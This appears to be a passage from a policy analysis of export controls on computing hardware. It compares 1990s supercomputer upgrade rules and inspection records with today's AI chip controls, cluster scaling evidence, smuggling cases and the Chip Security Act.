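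AI training has the same difficulties. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on Nvidia H100s in eight-chip servers, connected by InfiniBand, a fast data-center network. When they went from 128 chips to 2,048 and increased the work in proportion, each chip's output fell by 37 percent, so sixteen times as many chips did about ten times as much work. With a fixed amount of work per step, the decline was steeper, from 40 percent of the chips' theoretical speed in a group of 16 to less than 15 percent in a group of 256.

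Newer systems can scale much better. Nvidia reports that its GB300 chips kept 97 to 98.5 percent of their per-chip performance when it increased the number training a 671-billion-parameter model from 256 to 1,024. The larger model and faster links probably both helped. A licensing officer therefore cannot apply one standard discount to the performance of large clusters.

### Boards and clusters in the 1990s

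The shared-memory servers of 1995 came closest to making buying in stages equal to buying whole. An upgraded server was the same computer the manufacturer would have shipped with the new boards already installed. Apart from a restart, the only obvious loss was any extra cost of buying the boards later.

Clusters were a poorer substitute because their links were much slower. Goodman and colleagues found that about 16 workstations could match more integrated machines on many tasks, although hard data were scarce. Clusters did poorly on weather prediction and on large sets of equations in which each unknown depends on only a few others. Solving such equations can require processors to exchange data frequently.

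They concluded that officials could safely apply a limit based on shared-memory servers to clusters, but could not safely apply one based on clusters to servers. A cluster was at most about as useful as a server with the same rating, so a limit high enough to exempt clusters would also exempt much more capable servers.

The links between processors were also the hardest part of some machines to obtain. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) describes Intel's iPSC/860, a parallel computer with ordinary processors, memory and disks but with communication chips that Intel made itself. Intel had also spent hundreds of person-years on software to manage the machine, without which the hardware was "all but useless". Someone who bought the same processors one board at a time would have lacked both the chips and the software needed to make them work as an iPSC/860.

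The transputer, a British microprocessor of the same period, was much easier to expand because it had its links built in. The same software ran on one transputer or on a network of them, and users could assemble several hundred without much trouble. To prevent this, a manufacturer would have had to make boards that cut the links before they reached the edge, so that transputers could work only with others on the same board. A control on separate communication chips could have hindered a copy of the Intel machine but would not have affected transputers.

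### Old and new chips in one training run

In conventional AI training, many chips work on different examples and combine their results after every step. If some chips are slower, the faster ones have to wait for them, so adding fast chips to a slow cluster may bring little benefit.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google method that avoids most of the waiting. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model. A coordinating program divides the model into 24 fragments and merges the groups' versions of one fragment at each step, so it merges each fragment once every 24 steps. It can merge without waiting for a slow group and include that group's work later.

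The researchers tested the method on a 2-billion-parameter model using eight groups of Google's TPU chips, four of each of two types, which exchanged fragments over a data-center network. The project's physical runs used on the order of a thousand chips. The slowest groups were 18 percent behind the fastest, and the researchers added further variation in speed. When all the groups had to wait for each other, the system spent 84 percent of its time on useful work. With the new method it spent 100 percent, and the finished model did about equally well on tests. That result depended on a short grace period for slower groups, without which the average score on image tests fell from 37 to 26.

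Another of their experiments more closely resembles an upgrade, because the researchers added chips after training had begun. They doubled the number of groups for half of the total computation, and training took 25 percent less time. This is exactly the saving expected if the new chips did their full share of the work as soon as they joined, so the times may be partly calculated rather than measured. Conventional training took 2 percent longer with the same extra chips than without them, because it had to copy the model to the new chips and exchange more data over slow connections.

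Chips from different manufacturers are harder to combine because they also need different software. *H2* (2025) reports training a 100-billion-parameter model on 768 chips, 256 of each of three types, over a network that let chips read each other's memory directly. The mixed cluster did 109 percent of the work that the three types did separately. When it had to process the same amount of text per step as each separate group, it did 90 percent. With a fourth type, for 1,024 chips in all, the figures were 104 and 77 percent.

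A result above 100 percent is possible because the researchers gave the parts of the model that needed the most memory to the chips that had the most. A mixed cluster with such a result can still be slower than a uniform cluster of its best chips. At 109 percent, the 768 chips averaged about 119 tokens (fragments of text) per second each, while the best of the three types averaged 144 in a uniform group of 256. If that type had kept up the same speed in a group of 768, a buyer who could get it from the start would have had a cluster about 20 percent faster.

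Other tests have found moderate losses. *HeterMoE* (2025) reports that a cluster kept 95 percent of its output, on average, after older chips replaced half of its newer ones. In *HetCCL* (2026), adding two servers of another make to two servers with Nvidia A800s raised output by 56 percent, and doubling the mixed cluster to eight servers raised it by up to another 51 percent. Each purchase would have helped the owner, but output would have fallen well short of doubling.

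### Training across distant sites

Signals take longer to travel between distant sites, and the lines between cities usually carry less data than the cables inside a building. *Taming Latency and Bandwidth* (2025) describes severe slowdowns in training over such networks. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) reports that, in simulation, the delay alone could significantly reduce chip utilization at sites tens to hundreds of kilometers apart.

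A test by Nvidia suggests that good software can prevent most of this loss. The company trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. The single site reached 51 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, and the two sites together reached 49 percent. Each site combined its own results first, which reduced the data sent over the long line, and the chips kept calculating during the transfers. Nvidia sells the chips and benefits from showing that customers can use more of them. It also does not give the capacity of the line, so the test shows only that a well-equipped operator can achieve this result.

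Google's method needs much less network capacity. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods. In a simulation of eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, while the conventional one needed 198. The largest physical run trained a model much smaller than the most advanced ones, so the method might perform worse at their scale.

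Researchers are also working on combining clusters of Chinese chips. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a system of 64 Huawei Ascend chips at three data centers, with 3.2 terabits per second of capacity over 120 kilometers. A technique that works with Ascend chips could help an owner in China combine several clusters without importing anything to do so.

### Large models on slower links

The H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia sold to China under the October 2022 link-speed rule, is an accidental test of link controls. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the links between chips in the same server carried 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900. To partly compensate, DeepSeek gave each eight-chip server eight network cards of 400 gigabits per second.

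DeepSeek also designed the model to suit the slower links. V3 sends each token to several specialized parts of the model, called experts, and DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. It avoided a training technique that requires constant exchanges between the chips in a server. Up to 20 processing units on each chip handled communication instead of calculating, although some of that work would have been necessary with faster links too. DeepSeek's success shows that the slowdown from the slower links was tolerable, but measuring it would require the same training run on 2,048 H100s.

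The number of chips seems to have been the tighter limit. The same paper describes a network design that could connect up to 16,384 chips, but says DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a chip needs 1 gigabyte per second of link capacity for every 6.1 trillion operations per second to exchange data for the expert layers without interrupting its calculations. Faster links add little. For an H200, which performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the requirement is about 160 gigabytes per second. In practice, an H800's link inside a server reaches roughly this speed, but its network card reaches only 40 gigabytes per second.

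The simulations in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) show a similar pattern for a DeepSeek model on 256 chips. When the chips were linked in groups of four at 300 gigabytes per second, and a 200-gigabit-per-second network connected the groups, 53 percent of the communication took place while the chips were calculating. This share rose to 79 percent with groups of 32, links six times as fast and a network twice as fast. Doubling both speeds again and enlarging the groups to 128 raised it only to 81 percent.

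Slow links may be a greater handicap when many people use a finished model and want quick answers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates that V3 could in theory produce at most 67 tokens per second for a user over its original network, but about 1,200 on a newer Nvidia system that joins 72 chips with fast links. These estimates suggest that a control on links could slow an AI service considerably even if it had little effect on training.

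### What a sum of ratings leaves out

APP and TPP don't account for memory or communication, so they can rate a chip that is slower in practice above a faster one. In the H2 tests, the highest-rated chip had more than one and a half times the theoretical speed of the best performer, but trained the model 31 percent more slowly because it had half as much memory and spent more time communicating. An owner who replaced the best-performing chips with the same number of the highest-rated ones would have raised the cluster's rating but slowed this training run.

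Software can change usable performance even more. Nvidia says that six months of improvements to one training program made the same 256 chips nearly ten times as fast on DeepSeek-V3. The starting point must have been poor, but the cluster's hardware and TPP did not change. In the H2 tests, a cluster of 1,408 chips took 26 percent longer per step when the software divided the model evenly instead of fitting the work to each type of chip. Using a slower method of communication added only 10 percent to the step time.

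Despite these errors, a sum of peak ratings is useful to an official who has to allow for skilled engineers and better software next year, because it is an upper limit on what the owner can do with the hardware. It is a poor estimate of what a particular owner can do today. APP's exclusion of networked computers was a reasonable simplification when clusters of 16 workstations performed poorly at weather prediction, but it now leaves out most of the computing power in an AI data center.

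The evidence also weakens the case for controls on interconnection equipment. Entry 4A003 exempts network cards, although DeepSeek's cards were many times faster than the entry's limit of 2 gigabytes per second for other external links. The lines in Google's four-region test carried at most about 0.6 gigabytes per second. To prevent this kind of training by controlling links, a government would have to restrict ordinary telecommunications equipment. Controls are more practical for the special links within a server or a group of servers, which few companies make and which matter most when a system must answer quickly.

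### Which policies the evidence favors

The best evidence for licensing a computer at its largest configuration comes from the shared-memory servers. If an owner can expand a small server until it is as good as a full one, officials have good reason to treat the two alike. The AI results add little to this case, because a modern cluster has no fixed number of slots.

Supporters of higher limits can point out that workstation clusters, built from parts nobody could track, did some of the work of controlled machines. They can also use Amdahl's law to argue that a server somewhat over the limit is less dangerous than its rating implies. The second argument is weaker for AI training, where the newest large systems lose only a few percent of their efficiency as they grow.

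The tests on mixed chips support reviewing each addition as part of the finished system, because old chips keep much of their usefulness when new ones are added. They also show a weakness in the current procedure for AI chips, which does not require exporters to count the chips a customer already has. An officer who reviews the whole system can also ask about memory and links.

DeepSeek's experience is the best evidence for controlling chips rather than links. Its engineers found ways to work with slow connections, but they could not get 16,384 chips through better design. The same evidence counts against proposals to let buyers have more chips as long as the links between sets are slow. The "fixed set" would still hinder conventional training, but buyers could combine several sets by using a training method that exchanges little data, if each set could hold a copy of the model.

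Nvidia's two-city test supports counting linked data centers together under a limit on total computing power, since the chips lost only about 4 percent of their output. Google's results make a separate limit for each site look weaker. A company that rents chips from ten operators might be able to train one model on all the chips over ordinary connections, which strengthens the case for a single allowance for each customer.

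A direct comparison would settle much of this. Researchers could time a set of tasks on 758 H200s, the most that covered customers can receive at one site without a license, with all the chips in one hall on one network. They could then repeat the tasks with the chips split between two halls joined only by an ordinary commercial line. In a third test, they could replace half of the H200s with older chips of the same total TPP. The tasks should include training a large model, answering users' requests and simulating weather, because the slowdown is likely to differ among them.

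If the divided and mixed systems finished within 5 or 10 percent of the original's time, officials could add ratings with little error. If they took twice as long, a limit based on the sum would treat staged systems as about twice as powerful as they are, and the case for controlling links would be stronger. Engineers who did not develop the software should run the tests, since most of the best results so far come from companies demonstrating their own systems.

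## Whether unlicensed upgrades happen and can be detected

Processors that an owner adds later can do nearly the same work as processors bought at the start, so it matters how often owners add them without a required license. Accounts of export violations tend to mix three different events, which makes the evidence easy to misread. The Chinese university of 1998, whose server could hold 64 processors and would pass the civilian limit with its eighteenth, illustrates all three. A dealer who shipped the server full, without a license, would have illegally exported a whole machine. A dealer who shipped it with four processors and later knowingly sent enough boards for 18, again without a license, would have supplied an illegal upgrade. Expansion from four processors to 17 was lawful.

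Illegal exports of whole machines call for better checks on customers and shipments, regardless of the rules on parts. Lawful growth will continue until the government changes its limits or the way it rates computers. Only illegal upgrades would show that exporters and owners are breaking the existing rules on added parts.

### Computers that reached weapons laboratories

Nearly all the violations that investigators proved in the 1990s involved whole machines. In the best-known case, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. According to GAO, the Justice Department announced on July 31, 1998 that IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. had pleaded guilty to 17 counts of violating export laws. The company received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 a count.

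Another Russian weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, bought several computers from Silicon Graphics. According to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998), the sale became public in February 1997, when Russia's minister of atomic energy announced it. Press reports put the computers at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for military users. The head of Silicon Graphics said Russian officials had told the company the machines were for environmental science. GAO calculated that the laboratory could link them into a cluster of 9,000 or possibly 14,000 MTOPS, so it could have exceeded even the civilian limit without adding a board. Gary Milhollin, a critic of the relaxed controls, told Congress that the government would probably not have known about the sale if the minister had not boasted of it.

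The House select committee on technology transfers to China described a similar case. A Hong Kong dealer sold a Sun Microsystems computer that reached an institute in Changsha in March 1997. China's trade ministry later told American officials that the end-use statements were fictitious and that the real buyer was a company with military ties. Sun got the computer back that November.

One conviction on the committee's list did involve a part. In June 1997 Lansing Technologies, a New York company, pleaded guilty to exporting a Digital Equipment vector processor and a data acquisition control system to China in 1992 without the required license. Such a processor could have sped up a computer already in China. But the offense was the unlicensed shipment, which took place four years before the 1996 rules.

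### What the export counts include

By September 1997, American firms had sent 77 computers to China and 19 to India without licenses. The 1996 rules allowed such exports to civilian buyers for machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS, so the lack of a license does not by itself indicate a violation. Some of the buyers may have had military connections, but the totals do not show how many.

The Chinese machines had a combined rating of 239,037 MTOPS in GAO's figures, an average of about 3,100 each. A civilian owner of an average machine could therefore more than double its performance and stay within the limit, so many of these owners did not need to break the rules to expand.

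Sales then grew quickly. The House select committee counted 23 unlicensed exports to China in 1996, 123 in 1997 and 434 that exporters planned for the first nine months of 1998. Adding 23 licensed machines, it concluded that China might have received 603 since 1996. The actual total may be lower, because exporters had given notice of the 434 sales but may not have completed them all. About 77 percent of the machines were below 4,000 MTOPS.

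All these figures describe computers as exported. They would omit a server that shipped at 1,900 MTOPS and was later upgraded to 5,000, because exporters did not have to report computers below 2,000. They would still list a server that shipped at 3,000 MTOPS at that level, however many boards its owner had added since.

### No evidence, or no inspection?

In 1998 GAO asked government agencies about diversions and violations. They gave it no evidence that countries of concern had increased the power of American computers in violation of export restrictions. Opponents of tighter rules can fairly cite this finding, since the same agencies knew of several illegal exports of whole machines and were investigating them.

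Agencies were much less likely to discover an upgrade than a diversion. A diverted computer is missing from the place where the exporter said it would be, and the diversion may leave other evidence, such as a false customer name or a dealer whom investigators can question. An upgraded computer is still where it should be, with the right owner. If each new board was below the limit for parts, the shipping papers may also have been in order.

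Johnston cites one contrary report, a June 1997 *Defense News* article that said China had hundreds of American computers above 2,000 MTOPS. Buyers had reportedly ordered systems of about 1,900 MTOPS and then added boards. Two months earlier, William Reinsch of the Commerce Department had told Congress of only 47 American supercomputers in China. The two figures are compatible if Reinsch's was based on the machines' performance when shipped and the newspaper's on their performance after expansion.

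The newspaper's report and GAO's finding may also both be right. A bank in Shanghai that upgraded its server from 1,900 to 3,000 MTOPS broke no rule. The same upgrade at a missile institute would have needed a license if the board supplier knew about the server and its user. Some, all or none of the "hundreds" of expanded machines may therefore have been upgraded illegally.

Illegal upgrades were probably uncommon among civilian owners, who had plenty of room to upgrade legally. Military users had a much lower limit and therefore more reason to upgrade illegally. They could also start with a machine too small for exporters to have to report. GAO's finding is therefore least informative about military users, the group that mattered most.

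In November 1998, the Defense Department also warned that a buyer could give notice of a system below 7,000 MTOPS and later add processors below 2,000 MTOPS without anyone notifying the government. The department did not name a buyer who had done this.

### What a visit can establish

The main tool for checking on exported computers is the post-shipment verification, an on-site visit to confirm that a computer is where the exporter said it would be. These visits can catch diversions; in October 1999, GAO told Congress that a check still in progress had found two computers that might have gone to a military user in apparent violation of the rules.

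An inspector can confirm that a computer is present by finding it and reading its serial number, but it is much harder to determine how the computer is used. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that an owner can easily conceal what a computer is doing, and that the inspectors had no training specific to computers. Experts could learn more by reviewing the machine's internal data, but this would be expensive and intrusive.

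Detecting an upgrade means checking a computer's configuration, which is harder than checking its location but easier than checking its use. An inspector could open the cabinet and count the boards, or have the operating system list the processors, and then compare the result with the rating that the exporter recorded at shipment. This takes some training, but far less than working out whether a program simulates weather or a warhead. The American visits of the 1990s were not meant to check configuration, so a server that had grown from four processors to 18 could pass one if it was in the right room.

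The Commerce Department reported that all 104 of the checks it had completed by 1999 were favorable. According to GAO, a favorable check meant that someone had seen the computer and that nothing was inconsistent with the license or license exception. Inspectors did not count the processors, so the checks put hardly any limit on the rate of illegal upgrades. When a random sample of n systems contains no violations, one can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n. If inspectors had counted the processors in a random sample of 104 systems and found no illegal additions, that limit would have been 2.9 percent.

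### Few visits, and fewer in China

Visits to check on exported computers were rare before Congress required them. GAO found that American embassy staff made 20 checks on digital computers in three calendar years and that special teams from the Commerce Department visited 19 sites in 1997. American firms exported 3,967 high-performance computers between January 1996 and September 1997, so the number of machines checked in both kinds of visit was equal to at most about 1 percent of that number.

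The defense act for fiscal year 1998 required a visit to every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to a Tier 3 country, but it set no deadline. When GAO reported in October 1999, Commerce had completed 104 of 390 visits. Almost two-thirds of the remaining 286 were in China.

China had refused such visits for years on grounds of sovereignty, and agreed to them only in June 1998. The House select committee considered the terms useless. China treated American requests as non-binding, had its own ministry do the checking, and let American embassy staff attend only by invitation. It also ruled out any check more than six months after a computer arrived, so even an inspector who counted every processor would have missed boards added later.

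By November 12, 1998, officials had completed one check in China under the arrangement and had another pending. GAO reported in May 2000 that the arrangement did not cover machines that had arrived before June 1998, and that Commerce thought asking to see them would be futile. The Chinese office that was to issue the necessary end-use certificates reportedly had five staff.

America's allies Britain, Germany and France also did not let American officials make the visits, but their own officials did the checks and passed on the results. China refused GAO's auditors access to one of the three sites they asked to see in Beijing, and Russia wanted more notice for one site than the auditors' schedule allowed.

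The 104 favorable checks therefore came disproportionately from countries that cooperated. Even if inspectors had counted processors, the 2.9 percent bound would not have applied to China, which had received more of these computers than any other Tier 3 country.

### Smuggled chips in 2025 and 2026

Recent allegations are far larger in scale. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, an NBC News story from that June. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a server manufacturer, was indicted in March for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. These appear to be the same case. The charges and the dollar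 figure are prosecutors' allegations.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favors stricter controls, cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At an average of $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, enough for some 4,000 eight-chip servers. By comparison, the House select committee's highest estimate of the number of high-performance computers in all of China in the late 1990s was 603.

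The government is also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for possible violations. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the November 2026 rule describes Singapore and four other countries as diversion risks without giving the evidence for each. The article also questions how much new license requirements will help if enforcing the old ones could solve more of the problem.

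Every listed chip going to China needs a license, so the distinction between an illegal export and an illegal upgrade has lost most of its legal importance there. But it still matters for interpreting evidence, because a billion dollars' worth of smuggled chips proves that buyers can evade a control on chips, not that they are expanding systems they bought lawfully.

The case closest to an unlicensed upgrade is that of DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. FDD Action cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on Blackwell chips smuggled into China. If the report is true, a company with a lawful cluster obtained more computing power illegally. Its total computing power would be about the same whether it connected the new chips to the old ones or built a separate cluster, but an inspector at the original site would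 find the new chips only if they were connected to the old ones.

Examining hardware closely can reveal components that a check of its location would miss. For example, FDD Action reports that the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC is under investigation because some of its advanced chips were found inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, a Chinese AI processor.

FDD Action argues that the Bureau of Industry and Security cannot keep up with smuggling on this scale. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, also describes the bureau's resources as limited. Both groups advocate automatic location checks, so they have a reason to stress the weakness of human inspection. But the experience of the 1990s supports them, when Commerce fell far behind with only 390 computers to visit.

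### Checks on where a chip is

In 1996, analysts at RAND discussed electronic tags that could send an exported computer's location by satellite. Such a tag would have shown that the computer had been moved, but not that it had been upgraded by filling its empty slots.

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to establish security mechanisms for exported advanced chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*. The draft bill offered a choice between inspections, company statements and signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

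The time a chip takes to answer a message can show roughly where it is. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly. Signals in glass fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Beijing, because the round trip to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. A slow answer proves less, because a busy network can delay the answer from a nearby chip.

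Such a test works well for detecting that a chip has left Malaysia for China, but poorly for detecting upgrades, because all the buildings in Kuala Lumpur are about the same distance from Singapore. If a data center in Kuala Lumpur adds 100 chips that another Malaysian company bought lawfully, the test will still place every chip at about the right distance.

Officials could detect this addition if each chip also reported its exact site, or which other chips it was connected to, and someone kept a running total. Even then, the total would leave out chips that cannot report, including Chinese processors, gaming cards below the limits and perhaps many older chips. It would also miss expansion that happens when chips change customers, since a chip in Osaka would report the same location whoever was using it.

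*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic without legal training, quotes the version of the bill that the House committee passed in March 2026. The bill's list of acceptable mechanisms includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination, but Commerce would choose among the mechanisms and might never require an inventory. Rehman objects that the visits should be random or at very short notice, because owners who know when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment. This objection is especially strong for upgrades, because an owner can remove a few boards for a day far more easily than a whole computer.

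Two other provisions in the March text affect upgrades. The first would require a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations. An extra chip at an approved site would not trigger a report unless it was missing from somewhere else. The second would allow, but not require, Commerce to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. This record would be the most useful part of the bill for detecting upgrades, because officials could count the chips at each site.

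| Check | Would it reveal a missing item? | Would it reveal an added one? |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to confirm that a computer is present | Yes | No, unless the inspector also counts processors |
| Statement by the owner or seller | Only if it is honest | Only if it is honest and covers additions |
| Search for the serial numbers on a license | Yes | No |
| Full count of processors, repeated later | Yes | Yes, if the additions are there on the day |
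| Location signals from chips | Yes, if the chip has moved far enough | Only if the added chip reports and officials total the chips at each site |

The false papers in the Sun case show that a signed statement, the second row, may offer little assurance, although it makes it easier to prosecute someone who lied.

Companies disagree about whether location signals are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, though not in writing, that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America. NBC reported that other companies signed a letter in June supporting the bill and disputing the claim that it would hurt American sales abroad. Supporters expect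 it to help sales, because officials could approve more exports to countries such as Malaysia if they could tell when chips had left.

The Chip Security Act has moved quickly through Congress since the spring and was close to becoming law on December 9, 2026, but had not yet done so. wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a bill-tracking page, records its introduction on May 15, 2025 and a committee vote of 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026. In July, Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) relayed a report that the bill would join the Senate's version of the annual defense act. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on December 8. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) says this text includes the Chip Security Act and cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was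 on track to pass it within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that on December 9 the defense bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee and then to both chambers for final votes.

Even if the bill passes, location checks may take a while to start. Under the March version, Commerce would have up to a year, until about December 2027, to require basic mechanisms. It would have two years to assess stronger ones and up to two more to require them, so those requirements could come as late as the end of 2030. Negotiators may have changed these periods in the December text. The March requirement also applied to chips when companies export or transfer them, so it might never cover a chip that stays with its present owner.

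### Counting the same systems twice

Nobody has done the obvious study of counting the processors in a sample of exported systems and counting them again later. Officials would choose the systems at random from export records and note the number and type of processors and the number of empty slots in each system on delivery. Inspectors would return unannounced after one year and again after two, and count everything in the cabinet, including parts not on the license.

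They would then have to explain each change. A new board might be a repair, an addition that needed no license, or an upgrade made without a required license. The study would measure both lawful growth and violations, which call for different policies. If a third of the owners had expanded, all lawfully, stricter enforcement would achieve nothing, and the argument would be about the limits. If even a few percent had expanded illegally, and most of those were military users, there would be a strong case for reviewing parts more closely.

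The sample need not be huge. If 5 percent of systems had illegal upgrades, inspectors who counted the processors in 60 systems would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the rate were 1 percent, they would need to check about 300 for the same chance. Inspectors should sample military users and universities separately, because the many banks and hospitals in a combined sample would hide any difference in their upgrade rates.

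The main difficulty is getting access to the computers. Governments and owners with something to hide are the most likely to refuse inspection, so finding no unlicensed upgrades among those who agree would prove little about the rest. Officials could treat a refusal as a reason to withhold further licenses, which would give buyers who want more hardware some incentive to agree. They could also make access a condition of the original sale and require it for the computer's working life instead of six months.

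Sales records could provide a rough check where inspectors cannot go. If manufacturers had shipped 4,000 processors to a country on boards separate from complete servers, and owners had returned 1,000 failed processors, at most about 3,000 of the separately shipped ones could have been used for upgrades. This estimate would exclude secondhand and smuggled parts and would not identify the owners. It would show whether the number of possible upgrades was in the dozens or the thousands, which the export counts of the 1990s did not.
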